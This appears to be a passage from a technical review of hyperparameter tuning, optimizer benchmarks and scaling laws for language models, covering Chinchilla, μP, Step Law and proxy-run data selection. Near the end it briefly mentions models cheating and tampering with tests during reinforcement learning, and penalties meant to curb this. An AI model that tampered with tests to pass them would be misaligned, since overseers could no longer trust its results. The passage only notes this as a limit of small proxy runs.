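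The developer estimates $P(V \le v)$ as the share of observed scores no higher than $v$. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already derived the expected best of $n$ runs in this way. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the derivation because of inaccuracies in the version by Dodge and colleagues. It uses separate symbols for the number of trials run and the smaller budget $n$ for which the expected best score is estimated.

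Take a method A that scored 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78 with five configurations, and a method B that always scores 75. For $n = 2$ the calculation for A is:

| Score $v$ | $P(V \le v)$ | Chance that the better of two trials scores $v$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.80 |
| 72 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 8.64 |
| 74 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 14.80 |
| 76 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 21.28 |
| 78 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 28.08 |

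The contributions add up to 75.6, which is A's expected best score with two trials and is enough to beat B. With one trial, A's expected score is its average, 74.0, so it loses to B. With three trials, its expected best is 76.4. A paper that gave only the best scores would report that A beats B by 78 to 75, which doesn't help a reader who can run only one trial.

Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real models. They trained logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional neural network to sort film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive, running 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the neural network did after that. The models' best accuracies were 39.8 and 40.5 per cent respectively. In a second experiment, they compared three ways of feeding word representations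 to a classifier. One was best with less than two hours of computing, another between about six hours and a day, and the third with ten days.

Researchers can also use the formula to estimate roughly how much tuning went into an old result. BiDAF, a widely used question-answering model, was published with a score but no account of the tuning behind it. Dodge and colleagues needed 55 random trials, or about 18 days on a graphics processor, before their expected best score matched the published one. BiDAF's developers may have needed far fewer trials if they knew which settings to try. But another team can use the estimate to judge how much computation a similar result might take on new data.

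The calculation works only if the trials are independent random draws, so it does not apply to SMAC, Bayesian optimisation or tuning by hand. It also does not account for how the search space was chosen. If A's developers had already narrowed its ranges through years of experience, A would appear to need little tuning, and Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no way to correct for this.

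### A dispute over bias

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula underestimates the best score on average, except when $n = 1$ or the scores do not vary. The formula treats the observed scores as if they were all the scores that could occur, and lets the same trial come up twice. For method A, it averages over 25 ordered pairs, five of which are one trial paired with itself. Tang and colleagues count only combinations of different trials. With $N$ scores sorted from lowest to highest, their estimate is

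$$U_n = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, v_{(j)}.$$

A's five scores form ten such pairs, and the better scores in those pairs average 76.0 instead of 75.6. If B always scored 75.8, it would beat A at two trials by the first formula and lose by the second.

The bias mainly affects methods whose scores vary a lot, so it can disadvantage a method that is hard to tune but eventually performs well. Tang and colleagues found this in simulations based on real tuning results for two document classifiers, an LSTM and a simpler network. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough trials. When they estimated performance from 25 trials, the biased formula on average wrongly ranked the simpler network first for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also tested the common practice of computing error bars by resampling the observed scores. At a budget of 20 trials, intervals that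 should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 70 per cent of the time.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted the proof but still recommended the original formula. An unbiased estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off, and in their simulations the original formula had the smaller average squared error. They then ran 100 trials each of two text classifiers, one of which was better at every budget. When they repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials, the unbiased formula led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than the original did.

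In that last test, however, they set $n$ equal to the number of trials in the sample. The unbiased formula then returns the highest score observed, which is what most papers already report. The test is therefore good evidence against comparing best scores, but weaker evidence about the formula's usual use, estimating performance at budgets smaller than the one spent. With 100 trials, the curves from the different formulas looked roughly the same. A reader who has the full list of scores can compute both estimates and see whether the choice of formula changes the result of the comparison.

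Few papers gave readers such a list. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a major conference on language processing, against their own checklist. It asks for the computing equipment, running time, data splits, validation scores and code. If hyperparameters were tuned, it also asks for the range of each one, the best configuration, the number of trials, the search method and selection criterion, and the expected validation performance. The checklist built on one that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had introduced in 2018 and made compulsory for submissions in 2019. None of the 50 papers reported every item. While 74 per cent gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, only 14 per cent gave the search method, 10 per cent the number of trials and 8 per cent the search ranges.

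### Searches that support opposite conclusions

Two researchers can each report their hyperparameter search in full and still reach opposite results because they chose different searches. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this *hyperparameter deception*. They trained an image classifier using two searches, one that tuned only Adam's learning rate and one that also tuned $\epsilon$. The first search supported the claim that simpler optimizers beat Adam, and the second contradicted it. Error bars measure the noise within one search, so they don't show how the choice of search affected the result.

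Cooper and colleagues ask what a demon could achieve if it could pick any search space and seed, run as many searches as it liked within a time limit $t$, and delete the results that it disliked. They write $\Diamond_t\,p$ for "the demon can bring about $p$ within time $t$" and $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the reader concludes $p$". A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if, for every claim $p$,

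$$\neg(\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p).$$

If the demon can lead the reader to $p$, it must not also be able to lead the reader to the opposite. The demon stands for the worst case, but an honest researcher who happens to pick an unlucky grid can cause the same error. A sceptical reader could satisfy the condition by accepting $p$ only if the results support it and no search within the time limit could have supported the opposite, though in practice nobody can check every possible search.

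Their practical remedy uses random search. The researcher runs $K \times R$ trials, divides them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}},$$

where $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. With $\gamma = 0.1$, for instance, no configuration can be more than about 1.1 times as likely under one distribution as under another. If $K$ is 10 and the demon can afford 1,000 trials, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the number rises to 122 groups, or 1,220 trials, more than the demon has.

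The guarantee therefore holds only among people who already roughly agree on the search space. It does not cover the reversal that motivated the paper, because adding $\epsilon$ to a search allows values that previously had zero probability, and no finite $\gamma$ describes that change. Cooper and colleagues dealt with this in a preliminary search, moving the range of $\epsilon$ upwards until Adam's results began to get worse. They settled on values between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$, at which Adam is almost the same algorithm as momentum. Adam then did about as well as the simpler optimizers, as the mathematics predicts, and a critic could fairly say that the experiment no longer tested Adam as people use it.

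For the main experiment they ran 200 trials per optimizer and relaxed the rule. They drew 11 results at random, took the majority verdict, repeated this 10,000 times and accepted a conclusion only if a set share of the verdicts agreed. About 79 per cent of the verdicts were that plain gradient descent does not beat Adam. That is enough for a conclusion if the required share is 75 per cent, but not if it is 80 per cent. The required share therefore also has to be fixed before the results come in, though neither value would lead to the conclusion that plain gradient descent beats Adam.

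### AlgoPerf makes the search space part of the entry

A competition can settle some of these choices by rule. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly a training algorithm brings several different models to a fixed level of performance. It has two sets of tuning rules. Under the external tuning rules, each team submits a search space along with its algorithm, and the organisers try the same small number of configurations from it for every team. A very broad space will probably waste trials, and a very narrow one may contain no suitable settings for some of the models. Under the self-tuning rules, no one may adjust the settings for a particular model, so the program has to find good settings itself, and the time it spends doing so counts towards its measured training time.

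Distributed Shampoo won the first competition under the external tuning rules, and Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned decline in the learning rate, won under the self-tuning rules. Distributed Shampoo is a *matrix-based* optimizer, which treats the parameters of a layer as a table of numbers and transforms the whole table at once, whereas AdamW scales the update of each parameter separately. The competition ranked each algorithm together with its tuning instructions, which is closer to what a user gets. But its models were much smaller than frontier language models, and its rules depend on being able to run each model several times.

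### Optimizer claims for language models

Pretraining a language model costs so much that even a small speed-up is valuable, and researchers have claimed large ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list eight optimizers or variants reported by their developers to be about twice as fast as AdamW, and one reported to be three times as fast. They suspected that the AdamW baselines were weak. Many of the papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

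They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with about 130, 300 and 520 million parameters. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a fixed list, and kept a new value only if it lowered the validation error by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved, much like the first stage of ParamILS. Because the full search took a lot of compute, they ran it for only six combinations of model size and amount of training text. For six more, they searched only the settings whose best values had varied across the first six.

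To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's error at different amounts of text and read off how much text AdamW would need to match a rival:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{rival}}}.$$

No optimizer achieved a speed-up over AdamW of more than 1.4, which means reaching the same error with about 29 per cent less text. The fastest were all matrix-based, such as Muon and Soap. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up fell to about 1.1, or 9 per cent less text, and no longer led to better results on other tests. The AdamW model averaged 67.15 per cent on ten of these tests and the Muon model 66.98. The most accurate earlier claim was 1.4 for Soap, whose developers had tuned AdamW separately.

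Using the same settings for different optimizers can make a comparison unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, so fixing it at 0.1 for both would have handicapped Lion. In one experiment, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated its advantage over another optimizer, Mars. Wen and colleagues also traced a problem in a comparison between AdamW and the optimizer Sophia. Sophia's developers had found the best peak learning rate for AdamW, their baseline, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made that rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With proper shuffling, Sophia offered no significant speed-up for models below half a billion parameters. Finding the problem required the code, because a list of learning rates would not have revealed it.

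The study's evidence is weaker at its largest size, 1.2 billion parameters, because Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings there from smaller models instead of tuning every optimizer. They checked the predicted settings against a full search for AdamW at one amount of training text, and the resulting error was within 0.003 of the best, but they report no such check for Muon. If the prediction was worse for Muon, the true speed-up is above 1.1. They also extrapolate that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, nearly six times the size of any model they trained.

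The published selection rule comes with an example, so readers can compare the two. In the last step of the example, the limit on gradient size goes from 1 to 2 even though the error stays at 3.263 and the rule requires an improvement of more than 0.003. This step hardly matters, and the example may simplify what happened. Readers could check this in the published run logs.

### Two careful benchmarks that disagree

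Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar study at the same time, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. They agree with Wen and colleagues that some optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW, but disagree on which ones. At 720 million parameters, their best were AdEMAMix and Mars, both variants of Adam, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than Mars.

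Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. For their smallest models, Semenov and colleagues did much of their tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradient, which should help most with small batches. Semenov and colleagues' experiments partly support this explanation, because the ranking changed when they moved to larger batches. But Mars improved with larger batches, which does not fit the explanation well, and at 720 million parameters it did well with batches of a million tokens.

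Another possible explanation is the learning rate. For models of roughly similar size, Wen and colleagues settled on rates between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, which they partly carried over from smaller models. Neither team has shown which difference matters most, and Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix. The name Muon also covers more than one algorithm. Semenov and colleagues found that a version with weight decay on all parameters did much better than the basic one.

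Semenov and colleagues also lacked the compute for a full search at every training length, so they tuned at one length and reused the settings for others. When they tuned again for a run eight times longer, Soap and the improved Muon came closer to AdEMAMix, and AdamW did better with a setting of 0.999 for its average of squared gradients than with the usual 0.95. Even after 2,900 models, the ranking still depended partly on which training lengths they had tuned for. Schedule-Free AdamW, the AlgoPerf winner, did worse than tuned AdamW in most of their small-model tests. The two results are compatible, because AlgoPerf's self-tuning rules favored algorithms that worked without tuning, while Semenov and colleagues tuned everything.

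### Eight reporting items and one final run

Ranganath's 2026 survey of optimizers proposes eight items that every optimizer paper should report. The table applies them to a laboratory that tunes on proxy runs and then trains its large model once.

| Item | From the proxy runs | From the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Values tried for learning rate and weight decay | All values tried | One value of each |
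| Schedule type and warmup fraction | All versions tried | One schedule, with any changes during the run |
| Momentum or decay coefficients | All values tried | One set |
| Settings specific to the optimizer | All values tried | One set |
| Number of trials per optimizer | A count for each | One trial of one optimizer |
| Criterion for choosing the configuration | The rule applied to proxy results | None, since there is nothing to choose between |
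| Whether tuning used validation error, training error or other tests | The measure used | The same measure, at a smaller scale |
| Whether all baselines had the same tuning budget | Yes or no | No baseline to compare |

The laboratory could fill in the middle column without training anything new if it kept its records. Ranganath accepts that exhaustive tuning may be infeasible for expensive pretraining and asks only that researchers state clearly how limited it was. The right-hand column would be accurate but nearly empty. Ranganath also recommends curves that show how sensitive the result is to the learning rate and weight decay, but the laboratory could draw these only for its small models.

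Filling in the table would therefore satisfy all eight items as written but only partly serve their purpose. The items are meant to let readers judge whether a method won because of its merits or its tuning, but a final run isn't compared with another method. An outsider checking a learning rate needs to know whether the proxy results carry over to the large model, and none of the eight items covers this. Elsewhere in the survey, Ranganath recommends testing optimizers at several model sizes, which would provide some evidence of whether they do.

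## 2020 onward: settings for runs that cannot be repeated are chosen from small ones

A proxy run helps a developer only if its result still holds for a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. The developer can copy a setting from the small model unchanged, rescale it by a rule derived from theory, or fit a curve through results from several small models and extend it to full size. Developers used such curves to decide how large some of the biggest models of the early 2020s should be, and the first widely used curve led them to build models that were several times too large.

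### How large a model to train

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations, or six per parameter per token. With a fixed budget $C$, a developer who doubles the model must halve the text. A very small model cannot absorb everything the text contains, and a very large one sees too little text to train its parameters well. The best size lies in between, where the *loss*, the average error in predicting the next token, is lowest.

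In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell along a power law, which is easy to extend because it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. They concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of text as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write that this law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. One of its successors, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

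Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate with compute, each roughly as $C^{0.5}$. The gap between this law and the earlier one widens as a developer extrapolates further. With a thousand times more compute, the model should be 155 times larger under the earlier law and 32 times larger under this one.

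Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any of their training curves reached at each amount of compute, which gave 0.50. They also trained models of different sizes on each of nine fixed budgets, drew a parabola through the losses for each budget and read off its lowest point, which gave 0.49. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

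$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

$E$ is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited text. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ and setting the derivative to zero gives the best split:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

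If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, the exponent is one half. The fitted values gave 0.46. Although 0.46 is close to one half, this method put the best size at 40 billion parameters for the compute DeepMind had spent on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, while the team chose 70 billion.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicted that Gopher was too large for its compute budget and tested this with a single large run. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 points more than Gopher. The result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but it cannot show whether 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 40 billion.

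*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructs the data and re-examines the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Because of concerns about wide intervals and differences between the three methods, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the results with deliberately wrong parameter counts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. The main conclusions held despite sizable errors in the counts, but were most sensitive to additive or systematic ones. Kaplan and colleagues had made an error that mattered far more for small models than for large ones.

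### Where the first law went wrong

Kaplan and colleagues had trained nearly all their models on one learning-rate schedule, with a warmup of 3,000 steps and a slow decline over about 130 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the slow decline, because a model stopped after 5 billion tokens is still training at nearly the full rate, and its loss is higher than it would be after a schedule of that length. Kaplan and colleagues had called the choice of schedule "mostly irrelevant", but they had compared schedules on a model with only 3 million parameters. They also warned in an appendix that they might have failed to tune a setting that affects scaling.

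Porian and colleagues were the first to test whether the schedule explained the disagreement, using over 900 training runs. They reproduced the original result on 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then made corrections one after another.

| Setup | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
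| Count the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the decline to the length of each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Drop the decline, and tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction is to count a language model's last layer, which computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both the model's size and its compute. It accounts for about 10 per cent of the compute in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest. At those rates, a model of 10 million parameters is counted as 1 million and a model of 1 billion as 900 million. A hundredfold increase in size then looks like a 900-fold increase, which makes the line too steep.

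The warmup and the batch size both came from settings that suit large models. A model with 10 million parameters is best trained on about 200 million tokens, but the warmup lasted 1.57 billion, so training would end with the learning rate at only about an eighth of its intended peak. At about 524,000 tokens per batch, the model would also get fewer than 400 updates. Small models needed extra text to make up for the long warmup, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter. They then tuned the learning rate, the batch size and $\beta_2$, the AdamW setting that controls how quickly the running average of squared gradients discounts old values. The usual $\beta_2$ of 0.95 worked badly with small batches, where gradients are noisy and must be averaged over more steps.

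Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run changed the scaling exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this correction essential. The final setup used no decay and still reproduced their scaling law, predicting a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. Decay lowers the loss, and does so more at larger scale, but it has little effect on the best way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text.

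Not all of this applies to the published exponent of 0.73, because Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected the raw 2020 exponent of 0.88 for their oversized batches. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they tuned the optimizer but kept the other two faults, the uncounted layer and the long warmup. Those two faults therefore account for most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50.

The long warmup and large batches made the loss of small models too high, and their compute was undercounted because one layer was left out. These errors nearly cancelled, so the graph of best loss against compute almost matched the corrected one. A reviewer who saw only that graph would have had no reason to suspect the model sizes behind it. The faults had little effect on large models, but they mattered because they distorted the small end of a line that developers extended to larger runs.

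A record of the 2020 search would have listed the 3,000 warmup steps as a constant, outside the search space. Kaplan and colleagues published both that value and their formula for counting compute, so an outsider could have questioned either. It took four years and several hundred new runs to show that the warmup value and the formula had changed the advice.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the corrected rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text, because each answer then costs less to produce. An auditor who found a ratio of 200 tokens per parameter would have to know how much use the developer expected before calling it a mistake.

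### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted laws for model and data size but took their other hyperparameters from existing work and rules of thumb. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a learning rate copied from a small model can work badly on a large one. In simple image classifiers with layers between 256 and 8,192 units wide, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest.

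A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Before training, the weights are random, so many of the products cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Engineers correct for this by starting with smaller weights in wider layers. Training updates behave differently. Each one pushes the weights in a direction that depends on the inputs, so the changes tend to add up instead of cancelling. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, so if $x$ is the typical size of an input, one step changes the unit's output by about

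$$\Delta h \approx n\,\eta\,x.$$

The change is proportional to the width. To keep it constant, the learning rate must fall in proportion to $1/n$. A hidden layer that trains best at 0.004 with a width of 256 therefore needs

$$0.004 \times \frac{256}{8{,}192} = 0.000125$$

at a width of 8,192. Left at 0.004, each step would move the wide layer's outputs about 32 times too far.

If the rate were 32 times lower for the whole network, the layer that turns each token into a list of numbers would hardly learn. Its number of inputs does not grow with the width, so its updates were already the right size. Yang and colleagues therefore scale each kind of layer separately, in a scheme called the *Maximal Update Parametrization*, or μP. For Adam, the rules are as follows.

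| Layer | Learning rate | Variance of starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden layers | Proportional to $1/n$ | Proportional to $1/n$ |
| Output layer | Proportional to $1/n$ | Proportional to $1/n^2$ (usually $1/n$) |

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, need one more change. They compare two tokens by multiplying two lists of $d$ numbers, number by number, and adding up the products. μP divides this sum by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$. A developer can then tune a narrow model and use its settings in a wide one, with these factors applied.

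In one test, Yang and colleagues cut the width of GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They tuned this small model by random search and transferred the settings to the large one. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

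Better settings may not explain the whole gain, because the rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding token positions. The transferred model also diverged repeatedly at first, so the team switched it to more precise arithmetic but lacked the resources to repeat the rerun that way. A cleaner comparison used a smaller translation model. With equal compute for tuning, settings from a model a quarter as wide gave a median score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. Copying the settings without the scaling rules made training diverge.

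The theory covers transfer across width, but only experiments support transfer across depth, batch size and training length. The best scale for the starting weights did not transfer well across depth. Yang and colleagues also do not expect weight decay to transfer, because its best value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Citing μP therefore explains a developer's choice of learning rate but not its choice of weight decay.

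### Two formulas for the same settings

Other teams skip the theory and fit formulas to large numbers of small runs. In its 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, the Chinese developer DeepSeek predicted the best learning rate and batch size from compute alone. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, quote its formulas as

$$\eta = 0.3188\,C^{-0.1250}, \qquad B = 0.2920\,C^{0.3271},$$

where $B$ is in tokens. Their own formulas, which they call the Step Law, use the number of parameters and tokens separately:

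$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}.$$

Li and colleagues kept one case out of the fit as a test, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. They trained 120 such models with different learning rates and batch sizes to find the real optimum. The next table applies four published formulas to that case, taking $C = 6ND = 6\times10^{20}$. The last column gives the excess loss that Li and colleagues measured.

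| Formula | Learning rate | Batch size (tokens) | Loss above the best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.00035 | Depends on the loss | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek | 0.00081 | 1.83 million | 0.93% |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.0021 | 1.61 million | 0.37% |
| Step Law | 0.0016 | 1.11 million | 0.09% |

In the test case, which has 100 tokens per parameter, DeepSeek's formula gives half the learning rate of the Step Law and a batch about 1.7 times larger. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek's formula depends only on compute, so it gives the same settings for a small model trained on much text as for a large model trained on little, if the compute is equal. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train 2.2 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. DeepSeek's recommendations would not change, but the Step Law's learning rate would fall to 0.00072, slightly below DeepSeek's.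 The gap in batch size would widen, to 0.70 million tokens under the Step Law and 1.83 million under DeepSeek's formula.

The best peak learning rate also depends on the rest of the schedule. Many developers let the rate fall to a tenth of its peak, so a high peak also means a high final rate, which harms the end of training. A search under that rule therefore favours lower peaks. Li and colleagues always ended at 0.00001, and when they compared the two rules on a 1-billion-parameter model, the best peak was higher with the fixed final rate. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that the Step Law predicts only the peak and not the rest of the schedule. Someone who took the peak from one formula and the final rate from another developer's recipe would have a combination that neither source had tested.

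Formulas can disagree on the direction of an effect. An earlier Microsoft formula lowers the learning rate as the amount of text grows, while the Step Law raises it. The Step Law also enlarges the batch when there is more text, and larger batches usually tolerate higher rates. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for fitting the learning rate without the batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead fits the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and batch size, then derives the best batch size from the fit.

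In the 2020 experiments, loss fell with compute $C$ only as $C^{-0.05}$. At that rate, a developer whose choice of settings left the loss 0.93 per cent above the best would need about 20 per cent more compute to make up the difference.

None of these formulas comes from runs near the size of a frontier model. The Step Law's 3,700 runs cover several data mixtures and network shapes but stop at 1 billion parameters. Such formulas can fail badly beyond their range. The learning-rate rule that Kaplan and colleagues used subtracts a multiple of $\ln N$ from a constant, so the rate reaches zero at about 12 billion parameters and is negative for the full GPT-3. They warned that the rule breaks down above 10 billion.

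### Forecasting the result of a final run

Small runs can also predict how well the final run should do, which gives the developer something to compare it with. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report, which withheld the model's size and training compute, describes a fit of the form

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

to smaller models trained by the same method, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI says that it made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's results, and that it closely matched the final loss on a body of internal code that was not in the training data.

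OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecasts were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Some abilities did not follow a trend. On one task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

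An accurate forecast is evidence that nothing went wrong between the small runs and the large one, but it does not show that the configuration was the best available, because a recipe with a poor learning rate can also improve smoothly with size. Porian and colleagues found that a simple curve extrapolated well only after they had tuned the optimizer, so a failed forecast may be a sign of bad tuning. For an outsider, the date of the forecast matters as much as its accuracy. A developer cannot easily adjust a forecast after lodging it with an auditor before the run ends, whereas readers of the GPT-4 report must take OpenAI's word for the timing.

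Reinforcement learning had no comparable method until 2025, when Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The score in reinforcement learning is usually a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is its ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. Suppose two recipes both start at 20 per cent and have $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and makes half of its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 65 per cent but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half of its gain. After 1,000 hours the first leads by 35 per cent to 29, but after 16,000 the second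 leads by 56 to 48. A developer who compared only the scores of short runs would choose the first recipe, even though the second is better for a long run.

The study found that some choices mainly change how fast a model improves, while others change the ceiling on its pass rate. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer, for example, raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted the rest well. This extrapolation is much shorter than OpenAI's, and because it relies on data from the same run, the developer gets the forecast only after using half the compute. The pass rates came mostly from mathematics problems with checkable answers, and they do not measure the trade-off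 between performance and a penalty for cheating.

### When small runs mislead

Developers also use proxy runs to choose training data. A data team typically trains the same small model on each candidate dataset, with identical settings, and recommends the dataset with the lowest loss. Another team then tunes the large model's settings for that dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that identical settings can favour the wrong dataset. They compared a well-known collection of web text with a version from which they had removed more repetition. The original produced the better 125-million-parameter model at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition produced the better model when the rate was slightly higher.

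A simplified calculation for one training step shows how this can happen. The change in the loss on test data is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h,$$

where $g$ measures how well the dataset's gradient points towards lower test loss and $h$ measures how much the curve of the loss punishes a long step. Say dataset A has $g = 10$ and $h = 20$, and dataset B has $g = 8$ and $h = 4$, in arbitrary units. At $\eta = 0.1$, A lowers the loss by 0.90 and B by 0.78. At $\eta = 0.5$, A lowers it by 2.5 and B by 3.5.

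Wang and colleagues then ranked 23 datasets using small models and checked the rankings against those from larger models, which they tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A developer who relied on the small models' top-ranked datasets could get a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best. That is five times the gap between the two GPT-3 models in the μP test, although the losses come from different test data.

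Their remedy is to train the proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This produces poor models, but it nearly eliminates the second term in the formula, and the rank correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models they tested. They prove that the method works for a much simpler kind of model under certain conditions. For language models, they tested it on targets of up to 1 billion parameters, with a single pass through the data. The tests took over 20,000 training runs, which helps explain why nobody has published the same test at frontier scale.

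In both the data study and the scaling-law dispute, the problem arose because researchers held a setting constant to make a comparison fair, and the value they chose suited some candidates better than others. Tuning each candidate separately does not remove every problem, since the optimizer speed-ups that Wen and colleagues measured still shrank as their models grew. A trial history for proxy runs therefore needs to include the settings that the developer did not vary, and ideally results at several model sizes, so that a reader can see whether a ranking holds or changes as models grow.

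Some effects do not appear in small models at any setting. Porian and colleagues note that most abilities language models show without further training do not emerge at the model sizes they studied. The same limit can apply to safety settings. If a small model is too weak to tamper with tests, a developer can't use it to tune a penalty for tampering.

### What the search costs

The cost of tuning relative to the final run depends mostly on how far apart the two are in size.

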